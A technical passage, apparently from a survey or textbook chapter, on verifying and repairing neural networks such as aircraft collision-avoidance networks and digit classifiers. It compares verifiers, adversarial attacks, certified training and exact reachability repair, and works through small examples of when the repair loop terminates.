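On the digit and aircraft networks, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds more often than not, but the early-exit verifier finished sooner in most cases. In every round, the optimal verifier has to rule out any counterexample in the rest of $X$ that is worse than the one it found, whereas the early-exit verifier has to search all of $X$ only in the last round, when no counterexamples remain. On the two smaller kinds of network, the two verifiers' total times were mostly within 30 seconds of each other.

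The extra time also made some repairs fail. The table includes two variants that started with an attack and switched to the early-exit verifier when the attack found no more counterexamples. One used PGD with ten random starts, and the other used *SpecRepair*'s own attack, *SpecAttack*, which searches the whole input set for the lowest satisfaction value.

| Task | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | PGD first | *SpecAttack* first |
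|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 82.5% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Database index | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| Particle collisions | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The median accuracy after repair hardly depended on the source of the counterexamples. On the digits, it was 97.4% or 97.5% with all four sources. These results favour the early-exit verifier, which is also the kind that most developers can download. Boetius and colleagues prove that, in a constructed case, this verifier can keep the loop from ever ending, but they saw no sign of this in the experiments.

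### Attack first, verify last

Starting with PGD sped up the digit repairs considerably. PGD was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier, and its counterexamples could be more severe, which sometimes reduced the number of repair rounds as well. The PGD variant was the fastest of the four in 70% of the digit cases, the early-exit verifier alone in 26%, and *SpecAttack* in 2%. In the remaining 2%, the times were too close to identify a fastest variant. The optimal verifier was never the fastest.

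The same PGD attack generally found no counterexamples on the aircraft networks, although every network had some. A likely reason is that the digit properties cover only tiny changes to an image, while $\phi_2$ covers a wide range of encounters. A developer relying on PGD alone would have concluded that 34 faulty networks needed no repair.

*SpecAttack* again found counterexamples there about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the total time did not improve as much. In some cases it led to more rounds, or to networks that took longer to verify at the end. It gave no advantage on the digits because its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and each image has 784.

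In one case, the source of the counterexamples also affected the quality of the repair. The aircraft network repaired with *SpecRepair* again gave its original advice on only 14.5% of inputs when *SpecAttack* supplied the counterexamples, compared with 99.5% when the early-exit verifier supplied them. One network isn't enough to establish which source is safer in general, but the result is a reason to compare the repaired network with the original, whichever tool the loop uses.

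Bauer-Marquart and colleagues designed *SpecRepair* around this two-stage scheme. The tool alternates between attack and retraining until the attack finds no more counterexamples, and only then runs the verifier. If the verifier finds another counterexample, the tool goes back to retraining. The verifier typically runs only once.

Using attacks first and a verifier for the final check loses nothing, because a counterexample from an attack is as valid as one from a verifier. The guarantee comes entirely from the final check, so that verifier must be sound, but it doesn't need to find the worst counterexample.

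DL2 repaired every photograph case but only three aircraft networks, and it does not check its repairs with a verifier. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran one on its repairs for handwritten digits, only 10 of 100 passed.

### Adversarial training: a loop without the final check

For large image classifiers, developers usually rely on adversarial training, which leaves out the verifier altogether. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the goal as

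$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\text{net}_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change of at most $\epsilon$ to each pixel. The inner part looks for the change that makes the loss $L$ largest, and the outer part chooses weights that keep this worst loss small on average over the training images.

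Madry and colleagues gave the method this form in 2018, using PGD for the inner search. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of adversarial robustness research, they also set the usual test, which uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allows changes of up to 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255.

PGD may miss the worst change to an input, so the loss it finds is at most the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training thus minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Tjeng and colleagues put it. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss.

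Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust networks for CIFAR-10 classify 82% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, but only 27% to 64% under AutoAttack. The training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, even compared with an ordinary network of the same design.

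Newer training methods don't always improve on older ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on one small network and reports a robust accuracy of 50.09% for a method from 2020 and 49.40% for one from 2023.

Proven figures are lower. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained to be easy to verify, which classifies 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A verifier proved that 35.49% of the test images stay correctly classified under any change of up to 8. The difference between 64% and 35% doesn't show how many counterexamples AutoAttack misses, because the networks are different. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but no one has proven its 64% figure.

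### Are strong attacks enough?

The case for relying on attacks is that most known violations are easy to find. In the 2026 competition, the deliberately simple tool *SuperSimple* ran PGD and then made one quick attempt at a proof. It found 1,007 violations, while the winner found 1,182, perhaps partly because the winner entered more benchmarks (24 against 17). Attacks also work on networks that no verifier can handle. If a strong attack with many restarts finds nothing, any remaining counterexamples are probably rare, which may be good enough for some uses.

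But the competition can only count violations that some tool found. When an attack fails, violations may still exist, and the failure is especially weak evidence of robustness if the developers trained the network against the same attack. In *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024), adversarial training on handwritten digits cut the success rate of PGD from 96.78% to 4.92%. A different attack then succeeded on the same network 27.93% of the time, so testing only with PGD would have underestimated the failures by a factor of more than five.

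Results on photographs also depend on the attack. For one network trained with a method from 2025, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 62.29% under the weakest attack and 49.10% under the strongest test. *Auto-ART* recounts that the developers of AutoAttack tested more than 50 published defences and found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. One cause is gradient masking, where training leaves the counterexamples in place but makes the gradients around them useless to an attack.

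Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at ten chosen points each and to resist PGD everywhere else. AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps together found only 54 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The networks had at most 75 inputs, so the size of the search space alone doesn't explain the failure. In the two networks they examined, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs with correct answers. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide counterexamples, so the experiment shows that a strong attack can miss them but not how often it does in ordinarily trained networks.

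Verifiers also failed to find most of these points within 100 seconds. Usually they returned no answer, which is inconvenient but not misleading. In some cases, three well-known verifiers "proved" properties that the planted counterexamples violated. Two of them shared code that computed wrong bounds for layers that average neighbouring pixels, because it assumed that the averaged patches never overlap. Its developers fixed the error after seeing the test cases. A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the verifier's code, but such an error can be found and corrected. A failed attack involves no error to correct, and neither does a red team's failure to find anything wrong with a language model.

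## Can a network be trained on whole input regions instead of single counterexamples?

Networks can be trained on whole input regions, at least if they are small. A verifier computes certified bounds for whole regions, but the loop described so far trains only on the single points that the verifier returns. Certified training puts the bound into the loss. Once the bound rules out a violation anywhere in $X$, the network provably satisfies the property, without a separate verification step. However, most bounds overestimate the violation, so training also corrects failures that don't exist, which can reduce accuracy.

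### Interval bounds

The simplest certified bound comes from interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, illustrate it with a tiny network for a car's radar. One input is an object's speed relative to the car, $v$, which is positive when the object is getting closer. The other is its direction, $t$, in radians. The network computes

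$$p_1 = v + 0.5t, \qquad p_2 = v - t,$$

$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(p_1) - \text{ReLU}(p_2), \qquad y_2 = 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(p_1) + \text{ReLU}(p_2).$$

The car reports the object if $y_1$ is higher and ignores it if $y_2$ is higher. The property covers objects in front of the car that are stationary or approaching, which means $v$ from 0 to 5 and $t$ from 0.5 to 2.5. The car must not ignore these objects, so $y_1$ must be at least $y_2$, and the violation is the amount by which $y_2$ exceeds $y_1$. At $v = 4$ and $t = 1$, the scores are 1.5 and 5.25, so the violation is 3.75.

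Interval bound propagation covers all inputs at once by applying the same arithmetic to the ends of each range. For instance, it computes the lowest possible $p_2$ from the lowest $v$ and the highest $t$.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| $p_2$ | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| $\text{ReLU}(p_1)$ | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| $\text{ReLU}(p_2)$ | 0 | 4.5 |
| $y_1$ | −4.25 | 6.25 |
| $y_2$ | 0.125 | 7.625 |

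The worst combination in the last two rows is $y_2 = 7.625$ with $y_1 = -4.25$, a violation of 11.875. The true worst case is only 6.375, at $v = 5$ and $t = 0.5$. The bound is loose because the highest $y_2$ requires $\text{ReLU}(p_1)$ to be 6.25, while the lowest $y_1$ requires it to be 0.25. No input gives both, but the intervals don't capture how the two scores depend on each other.

Splitting the input set tightens the bound. If we cut the speed range at 2.5, the bound is 5.625 for the slower half and 9.375 for the faster half, so no input in the whole set can have a violation above 9.375. Cutting the direction range at 1.5 as well gives four regions with bounds between 3.125 and 9.125. In the region that contains the worst input, the bound exceeds the true largest violation, 6.375, by the region's width in speed $v$ plus a quarter of its width in direction $t$. Smaller regions therefore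 bring the bound as close to 6.375 as we like, and cutting the speed range helps much more than cutting the direction range.

A better kind of bound can do the same without splitting. Linear bounds, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain in detail, limit the output by a linear function of the inputs instead of a single number. In the radar network, $p_1$ is never negative, so its ReLU is always on and needs no approximation. The other ReLU can be on or off, and over the range from −2.5 to 4.5 it never rises above the straight line $\frac{4.5}{7}(p_2 + 2.5)$. Putting this line in its place gives

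$$y_2 - y_1 \;\le\; \frac{90 + 22v - 43t}{28}.$$

The right-hand side is highest at $v = 5$ and $t = 0.5$, where it equals 6.375, the true worst case. The bound is exact here because the line happens to meet the ReLU at the input where the violation is largest. In a deeper network, each approximated ReLU adds some error, and later layers can multiply it.

### What changes when training uses the bound

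For any property, the violation that an attack finds can't exceed the true worst violation, which can't exceed the certified bound. If an attack on the radar network stopped at $v = 4$ and $t = 1$, it would find a violation of 3.75, while the true worst violation is 6.375 and the certified bound is 11.875. Adversarial training lowers only the violation that the attack finds. Certified training lowers the certified bound, and when that bound reaches zero, the true worst violation must be zero too.

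Standard training software can train on the bound because it is computed with additions, multiplications and maximums, so it has a gradient with respect to the network's weights. But if the bound is loose, its gradient can point in a poor direction. For example, the weight that connects $\text{ReLU}(p_1)$ to the score for reporting, $y_1$, starts at 1. Raising it by 0.01 would reduce the violation at the true worst input by 0.0525, because $\text{ReLU}(p_1)$ is 5.25 there. The interval bound would drop by only 0.0025, because it uses the lowest value of $\text{ReLU}(p_1)$ in the range, 0.25, to calculate $y_1$. Training on the bound would therefore hardly change this useful weight. After the speed range is cut at 2.5, the bound for the faster half uses 2.75, and the weight gets a larger correction.

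Training with a loose bound also imposes a stricter requirement than the property. Without splitting, the interval bound reaches zero only if the highest score for ignoring, over all inputs in $X$, is no higher than the lowest score for reporting. The property only compares the two scores at the same input. Many networks that never ignore a dangerous object would fail the stricter test, and those that pass may fit the training data less well. Splitting $X$ into small regions relaxes the requirement, because the bound then compares scores only between inputs in the same region.

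Training on certified bounds predates the work of Lin and colleagues. They credit Mirman and colleagues with an early version in 2018, and note that Gowal and colleagues later used plain intervals to train image classifiers that beat the best earlier methods at verified robustness. In that work, each region is a tiny box around one training image, so the bounds stay fairly tight. Even then, the training can greatly reduce accuracy. The verifiable photograph classifier in the previous section got only 57% of unaltered images right. The aircraft properties cover large ranges of speed, distance and angle, which makes the overestimate much bigger, so Lin and colleagues combined the method with splitting.

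### How ART trains and splits

ART stands for abstraction refinement-guided training. Its correctness loss is the sum, over all regions, of the certified bound on how far the network's output can be from the nearest allowed output. This distance is the largest of the individual distances if a property requires several conditions at once, and the smallest if any one of them is enough. In the radar example, the distance is the violation divided by $\sqrt{2}$, because Lin and colleagues measure it at right angles to the line $y_1 = y_2$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ doesn't change which outputs have zero distance.

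The algorithm keeps a list of regions that together cover $X$ and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the correctness loss over all regions and the ordinary loss on the labelled training data.
2. If the correctness loss is zero and the ordinary loss is below a chosen limit, stop and return the network.
3. Add the two losses and change the weights by one gradient step.
4. Pick the $k$ regions with the largest correctness loss.
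5. Cut each of them in half along one input, and put the halves on the list in its place.

In step 5, ART scores each input by multiplying the region's width along that input by the gradient of the correctness loss with respect to the input's range. It chooses the input with the highest score because a cut there is likely to tighten the bound most. For the radar network, ART would cut the speed range first.

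If the bounds are sound, a correctness loss of zero proves that the network produces only allowed outputs on $X$. No region can contribute a negative amount to the loss, so each must contribute zero. The bound for a region covers every output the network can produce there, so all of those outputs are allowed. Cutting a region in half never loses an input, so the regions still cover all of $X$. The argument holds for any way of choosing the cuts, which affects only how long training takes.

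On the radar network, with a step size of 0.01, ART reached zero after 11 rounds and 76 regions. But *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) points out that ART is not guaranteed to reach zero, and the finished network may be less accurate than an ordinary one. Training could also get stuck at weights where every small change increases the total loss. CT-BaB, a method for neural controllers covered in a later section, also splits regions during training.

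### ART on the aircraft networks

Lin and colleagues tested ART on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which violated at least one of their properties. Each network had to satisfy every property that applied to it. Like Boetius and colleagues, they sampled inputs at random and took the original network's answers as correct, so accuracy means agreement with the original network. They used 10,000 inputs for training and 5,000 for testing. ART used linear bounds rather than intervals. It made up to 5,000 regions before training, then split as many as 200 more in each of at most 100 rounds.

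With splitting, all 45 networks reached a correctness loss of zero, compared with 34 of the 36 faulty networks and 8 of the 9 safe ones without it. Splitting also raised average accuracy on the faulty networks from 94.45% to 96.10%, and it took little extra time (69 seconds per network instead of 58).

The nine safe networks are a better test of how much accuracy the method loses, because none of their original answers break the rules. Their average accuracy after ART was 96.25%, so ART changed the advice on almost 4% of inputs in networks that needed no repair. The loose bounds may not explain all of this change, some of which could come from retraining on only 10,000 samples. Lin and colleagues did not report results for the same retraining without the correctness loss.

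ART did less well on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. This task has 500 properties, each about the region around one data point. The original network satisfied 328 of them with an accuracy of 99.87%. ART proved 481 but then made no further progress on the other 19, and accuracy fell to 96.83%. Without splitting, it proved 420, and accuracy fell to 86.3%.

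Lin and colleagues also compared ART with training on single points, using eight aircraft networks that together cover all ten properties. One variant used 5,000 random points from the properties' input sets, and the other used all the counterexamples that the verifier ReluVal returned. Both also used the ordinary training data. The counterexample variant had stopped improving after 20 rounds. Both variants left most networks in violation of their properties, and accuracy sometimes fell a lot.

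Counterexample training may still work on these networks despite this result. Boetius and colleagues used *SpecRepair*'s growing penalty to repair all 34 networks that violated $\phi_2$, although they enforced only that property. Lin and colleagues describe no similar penalty. The comparison is better evidence that a loop needs some way to make sure each counterexample is eliminated before it looks for the next one.

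### Computing the unsafe region exactly

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) avoids loose bounds by calculating exactly which outputs a ReLU network can produce. The analysis divides $X$ into pieces within which no ReLU switches between on and off, so the network is linear (plus a constant) on each piece. Each piece has flat sides, and the network maps it to another shape with flat sides, so the analysis only has to track the corners. It then takes the forbidden part of each output shape and traces it back to the inputs that produce it.

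In the radar network, only the second ReLU can switch, and it does so where $v = t$. On the side where $v$ is smaller, that ReLU is off, and $y_1$ is always higher than $y_2$, as the property requires. On the other side, the difference is

$$y_2 - y_1 = 1.5v - 2.25t,$$

which is positive whenever $v$ is more than 1.5 times $t$. The unsafe inputs form a four-sided region with these corners:

| $v$ | $t$ | Violation |
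|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.375 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 3.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

This region takes up 55% of $X$. An optimal verifier would return only the first corner, from which the developers can learn how bad the violation gets but not how far it extends.

The loss sums the distance from each corner's output to the closest allowed output, with a very small margin to push the outputs past the limit. Choosing the closest allowed output is meant to change the network as little as possible, as in the household-robot experiment by Zavatteri and colleagues. Yang and colleagues use all the corners to avoid searching for the worst one, and because the corners spread over the entire unsafe region.

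In each round, the tool computes the unsafe regions, retrains the network for 200 passes, and runs the analysis again. It stops when the analysis finds no unsafe region, or after 100 rounds. It must repeat the analysis because retraining moves the boundaries between the linear pieces, so good outputs at the old corners don't prove that the new network is safe. In this respect the method is closer to the counterexample loop than to ART. It still trains on points, but its verifier describes every unsafe region instead of returning a single example.

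Yang and colleagues tried two versions. One uses only the loss on the unsafe regions and needs no training data. The other adds the ordinary loss on sampled data to keep the network close to the original. They ran both versions and ART on the aircraft networks. They counted 35 faulty networks and attributed the usual figure of 36 to rounding errors.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Average accuracy |
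|---|---|---|---|
| ART without splitting | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with splitting | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Yang and colleagues, no training data | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Yang and colleagues, with training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

The last row looks slightly better than it should, because it uses the best of six settings for each network. The version without data used one setting throughout and did almost as well, so it would be easier to use in practice.

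Yang and colleagues suspect that ART is less accurate because its bounds are loose. Results for one network, N21, support this explanation. N21 violated $\phi_2$ but already satisfied $\phi_3$ and $\phi_4$. ART changed the network's outputs across the whole input range of $\phi_3$ and $\phi_4$, while the exact method left them almost unchanged. However, the two methods also train very differently. In some runs of ART, accuracy dropped below 20% near the start, then recovered as training on the sampled data continued. A network that has changed so much is unlikely to return to all of its original outputs, even if the bounds later become tight.

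Exact analysis can take much longer than ART. On 33 of the networks, the method took 65.5 seconds on average, compared with 89.2 for ART with splitting, though the slowest run took 230 seconds. The other two networks, N19 and N29, have properties that cover much larger input ranges, which contain many more linear pieces. The method took almost two hours on N19 and about one hour on N29, while ART finished each in a minute and a half.

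*SpecRepair* left a median of 99.5% of the advice unchanged, so it altered the networks about as little as the exact method did, though it repaired a smaller share of them and usually took longer. The tasks and test inputs were not the same, so small differences mean little. Still, both methods that train on real violations preserved the original networks better than the one that trains on bounds.

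Yang and colleagues' *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks* presents the tool behind this method, Veritex, which can also run a faster approximate analysis. Another way to use whole regions is to calculate the new weights directly. Fu and colleagues (2022), in *REGLO*, do this for a property that limits how much a small change in input may change the output, anywhere in a region. The network can violate this property only where its slope is steep, so they first look for steep regions. They then use certified bounds on those regions to find the smallest weight change that provably removes the violations.

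### Repairing a controller that learns from rewards

Many controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards for good results. This training has no list of correct answers, and the closest allowed action may be a poor one because its effects unfold over many steps. Yang and colleagues therefore run the controller from each corner of the unsafe regions and give every forbidden action a penalty equal to the lowest reward seen in the original training.

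Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated rocket that has to land on a moving barge. Two properties require the controller to steer against a tilt of 6 to 20 degrees when the rocket is already rotating further in that direction. They repaired each of three faulty controllers five times. Every repair satisfied both properties after two to six rounds, which took between 5 and 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 of the 15 repairs, by up to 8.8%. It fell in the other four, by 16.5% in one case and 8.4% in another, though Yang and colleagues call these losses trivial.

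These properties concern only single decisions. A developer may also want to prove that the rocket will eventually land, which depends on a long series of decisions and on how the rocket moves. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) makes such proofs possible by changing the network's input. It divides the system's possible situations into boxes and gives the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact situation, so the network chooses the same action for every situation in a box. A system described by two numbers needs four inputs, a lower and an upper limit for each number.

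One example from Jin and colleagues is a car in a valley that has to build up speed to reach a hilltop. Suppose the current box covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02, and the network chooses a force of 0.001. By the equations of motion, the next position is then between 0 and 0.22 and the next speed between about −0.0015 and 0.0189. (They print −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the speed, which doesn't follow from their equation.) If all boxes have the same size, this range overlaps four of them, and the tool records all four as possible next boxes.

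Doing this for every box that the car can reach produces a finite map of possible moves. A model checker, a standard tool for verifying finite systems, can then test whether every path through the map leads to the hilltop. If the test fails, the tool does the following:

1. Take the boxes in which the property fails.
2. Cut each one in half, but only along the quantities that the property mentions. For the hilltop this is the position.
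3. Continue training with the smaller boxes, then build a new map and test it again.

Cutting along every quantity would increase the number of boxes much faster, since a failed box in a system with $n$ quantities would be split into $2^n$ smaller ones.

Some of the failures are spurious, because a box may include situations that the system never reaches. It is difficult to check whether a failure is real, so Jin and colleagues cut the box in either case. A false alarm then leads to another round of training and verification, but the map becomes more precise.

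They trained controllers for six standard control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and property. All 16 passed verification, and simulations found no violations. For comparison, they trained ordinary controllers and checked them with another verifier, Verisig 2.0. It proved eight of the 16 combinations, could not decide two, and did not support the type of property in the other six. Simulations found violations in both undecided combinations and in one of the unsupported ones. So the ordinary controllers failed in at least three combinations, but the other five unproved cases are little evidence about which training method is safer.

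The more interesting result is that larger networks hardly slowed down Trainify's verification, because the network only has to choose one action per box:

| Task | Network | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the hilltop | 2 layers of 16 | 27 s | 46 s |
| Car reaches the hilltop | 2 layers of 200 | 29 s | 3,709 s |
| Cart on a spring stays in range | 3 layers of 100 | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
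| Cart on a spring stays in range | 3 layers of 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |

Verisig was faster on one of the other tasks, and Trainify needed almost an hour for a cart that balances a pole. Training also took longer with boxes, about twice as long for the cart on a spring. Rewards were close to those of ordinary controllers, slightly higher on some tasks and slightly lower on another. The method requires exact equations of motion with no randomness, so its proofs apply to a real machine only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately.

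### How many regions are enough?

All of these methods need more regions to be more precise. For the radar network, cutting the speed range into 100 parts and the direction range into 10 gives 1,000 regions, enough to bring the interval bound within 0.1 of the true worst case in every region. Halving the width of every region along both inputs multiplies the number of regions by four. Doing the same along all five inputs of an aircraft network multiplies it by 32, and for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit it is infeasible. Training also has to keep intermediate results for each region in memory to compute the gradient.

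Splitting only the worst regions saves most of this work. In an earlier version of their paper, Lin and colleagues trained eight aircraft networks to zero correctness loss with between 1 and 2,836 regions. Without splitting, two of the eight did not reach zero loss within 2,000 rounds. The hardest network took 54 seconds on a laptop. Graphics processors help further because they can compute bounds for many regions at once, and Li and colleagues report that their verifier handles tens of thousands.

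A developer who can't process enough regions gets looser bounds, which lead to a less accurate network or one that never reaches zero loss. For properties with few inputs, training on regions is a practical alternative to the counterexample loop. Exact analysis preserves the network best in these cases, if it finishes in time. With many inputs, splitting the input ranges stops being useful, which leaves certified training on very small regions or training on single points.

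## Is the loop guaranteed to stop?

The loop is not guaranteed to stop for ordinary neural networks. Researchers have proved that it stops for simpler models, such as straight lines and single neurons, but it can run forever on a network with just two ReLUs. Extra conditions restore the guarantee, but the resulting limit on the number of rounds is usually far higher than anyone could run.

Developers would like to know that every removal step succeeds, that the number of rounds is finite, and that the final network has the lowest loss the property allows. Most theorems are about the number of rounds and assume that the removal steps succeed.

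Retraining can fail to make the network satisfy the property on every listed input. Sometimes no weights do so, and sometimes such weights exist but training doesn't find them. Training may also fix the newest counterexample but break an older one, so the loop can keep returning to the same counterexamples.

Even deciding whether a repair exists is hard, because it requires searching for suitable weights as well as verifying the network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies a version in which only a limited number of weights may change. If the weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is at most one level above verification in the standard ranking of hard problems. If they can take any value, the problem falls in a different and probably harder class, because the unknown weights are multiplied by the unknown values inside the network.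 Both results are upper limits on the difficulty, and Wurm suspects that repair is this hard but has not proved it.

The lowest-loss part is easier to prove because, once the loop has stopped, it follows from the earlier argument about short lists. The proof by Boetius and colleagues uses only the last check, so the earlier counterexamples need not be the worst ones. However, the removal step must reach at least a local minimum, and a tool like *SpecRepair* may not do so because it stops training once the listed counterexamples are gone.

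### Straight lines and single neurons

The first termination theorem covers models whose satisfaction function is linear in the input. Examples are linear regression, linear support vector machines (classifiers with a flat boundary between two classes) and deep networks without ReLUs. The input set must be bounded and have flat sides, like a box.

The proof by Boetius and colleagues extends what happened in the straight-line example:

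1. A linear function over a box is always lowest at a corner, so an optimal verifier can return a corner every time.
2. A box has finitely many corners. If the loop goes on long enough, the verifier must return one that is already on the list.
3. The retrained model satisfies the property at every listed input, including that corner.
4. No other input has a lower satisfaction value, so the model satisfies the property everywhere and the loop stops.

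The argument works for any loss, because it never uses $J$.

A single ReLU neuron is not linear, but the worst case is still at a corner. As we increase one input and hold the others fixed, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises. So we can start at any worst input and move its first number to whichever end of the range does not raise the satisfaction function. Repeating this for the other numbers takes us to a corner that is just as bad. The theorem therefore also covers single ReLU neurons and sigmoid neurons, which use a smooth S-shaped curve and serve as simple classifiers.

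This version requires the verifier to return a corner when several inputs tie for worst. Ties are common with a ReLU because its output is zero wherever it is off. The sliding procedure turns any worst input into a corner, so the requirement is easy to meet.

The number of rounds this allows depends on the number of inputs. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but a box around an image with 784 pixels has $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$.

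With one input, each property has only two corners, so Boetius and colleagues could repair the database-index lines with a single quadratic program and no loop. An exact loop would have matched the quadratic program's 72% success rate at the tighter error limit, because the theorem applies to these lines. *SpecRepair* and labelled data fell short of that rate because their removal steps were inexact and they ran for only a few rounds.

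None of this holds for a network with two ReLUs instead of one. The network $1 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, written earlier as $1 - |x|$, is highest at $x = 0$, in the middle of the range from −1 to 1. Retraining can move that peak to any of infinitely many other points, so the verifier may never return the same input twice.

### Input sets without limits

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop can run forever if the property covers an unbounded set of inputs. The core of their proof is a network with one weight and two outputs,

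$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(-\theta), \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(\theta - x).$$

The property requires $y_1 + y_2 \ge 1$ for every real $x$. The loss is $\text{ReLU}(-\theta)$, which is zero whenever $\theta \ge 0$.

Suppose training starts with $\theta = 1$. Both outputs are zero for every $x \ge 1$, so these inputs are equally bad, and the verifier might return $x = 1$. The easiest way to fix this input is to raise $\theta$ to 2, which makes $y_2$ equal to 1 there and keeps the loss at zero. Now every $x \ge 2$ is a counterexample. The verifier returns $x = 2$, retraining raises $\theta$ to 3, and the loop continues forever.

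The right answer is $\theta = -1$, which makes $y_1$ equal to 1 for every input, at a loss of 1. The loop never reaches it because at every stage a larger $\theta$ fixes the finite list with no loss, and each such repair moves the network further from the solution.

This result has little bearing on practice. Common properties have bounded input sets, such as the ranges of speed and distance for the aircraft networks. Gradient-based training would also get stuck before the first repair, because the satisfaction function is flat around the worst counterexamples, leaving no gradient to follow. The loop can run forever only if a solver removes the counterexamples. Even a solver might end the loop in the two-weight network that Boetius and colleagues build from this example, by setting one weight to exactly zero.

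### Ordinary networks on bounded inputs

The most important case is a network with many ReLUs and a bounded input set. In 2023, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop stops in this case. They could not use the corner argument, and it is hard to build an example that runs off to infinity when the inputs are bounded.

Later papers have not proved that the loop stops in general. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop has no general guarantee but works well in practice. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues still cited the 2023 results when they wrote that repair by fine-tuning does not guarantee termination or progress.

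A small example shows that the answer can't be a plain yes. Take the network

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(\theta - x)$$

with inputs from 0 to 1, and require $y$ to be at least 0.5 everywhere. Only $\theta$ may change, and the loss is its size, $|\theta|$. The verifier always returns the worst counterexample, and retraining always finds the smallest $\theta$ that fixes the whole list.

For any $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5, the output falls until $x = \theta$ and then rises, so the worst input is $x = \theta$, where the output is also $\theta$. Fixing an input $x$ requires $x + 2(\theta - x) \ge 0.5$, so the new $\theta$ is halfway between the counterexample and 0.5.

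| Round | $\theta$ | Worst input | Output there | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |

The violation halves in every round and never reaches zero, although $\theta = 0.5$ would satisfy the property.

If all the weights could change, retraining might make a different change, such as adding 0.5 to the output. But if $J$ measures the distance from the old weights and penalizes changes to the other weights heavily enough, retraining leaves them unchanged and the same sequence follows. So even with an optimal verifier, perfect removal steps and a bounded input set, the loop isn't guaranteed to stop for every loss. Whether it stops for the losses that developers normally use is an open question.

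This failure is much milder than the one with unbounded inputs, because $\theta$ approaches the right answer. After ten repairs the violation is below 0.0005. In double-precision arithmetic, rounding would end the sequence after about 50 rounds.

### When any counterexample will do

An early-exit verifier can cause a worse failure, even in a linear model for which an optimal verifier guarantees termination. In an example from Boetius and colleagues, the model is $y = \theta - x$, the inputs range from 0 to 1, and the output must not be negative. Retraining picks the $\theta$ closest to zero that meets this requirement on every counterexample in the list.

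The model starts at $\theta = 0$, so every input above 0 is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier returns $x = 1/6$. Retraining raises $\theta$ to $1/6$, just enough to fix that input. The next counterexamples are $1/4$, $3/10$ and $1/3$, and in general

$$x_N = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}.$$

Each counterexample is slightly larger than the last, so it is valid for the current model, and $\theta$ increases but stays behind the counterexamples. Both approach $1/2$ and never pass it. The property requires $\theta = 1$, so the output at $x = 1$ stays below $-1/2$ however long the loop runs. An optimal verifier would return $x = 1$ in the first round, and a single repair would then satisfy the property.

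This example relies on an extremely unlikely sequence of counterexamples. The verifier could return any input between the current $\theta$ and 1, but it always returns one close to $\theta$. If it returned one at random, $\theta$ would soon pass $1/2$, and the remaining violation would halve on average with every repair, though it would never reach exactly zero. The experiments described earlier showed no sign of either problem.

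### Leaving a margin

In both of these examples, retraining fixes each counterexample only just, so the next one can lie arbitrarily close to it. A margin prevents this. Suppose that

- every removal step succeeds and leaves a satisfaction value of at least $d$ on all listed inputs, where $d$ is above zero;
- for every network the loop tries, the satisfaction function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs; and
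- the input set is bounded.

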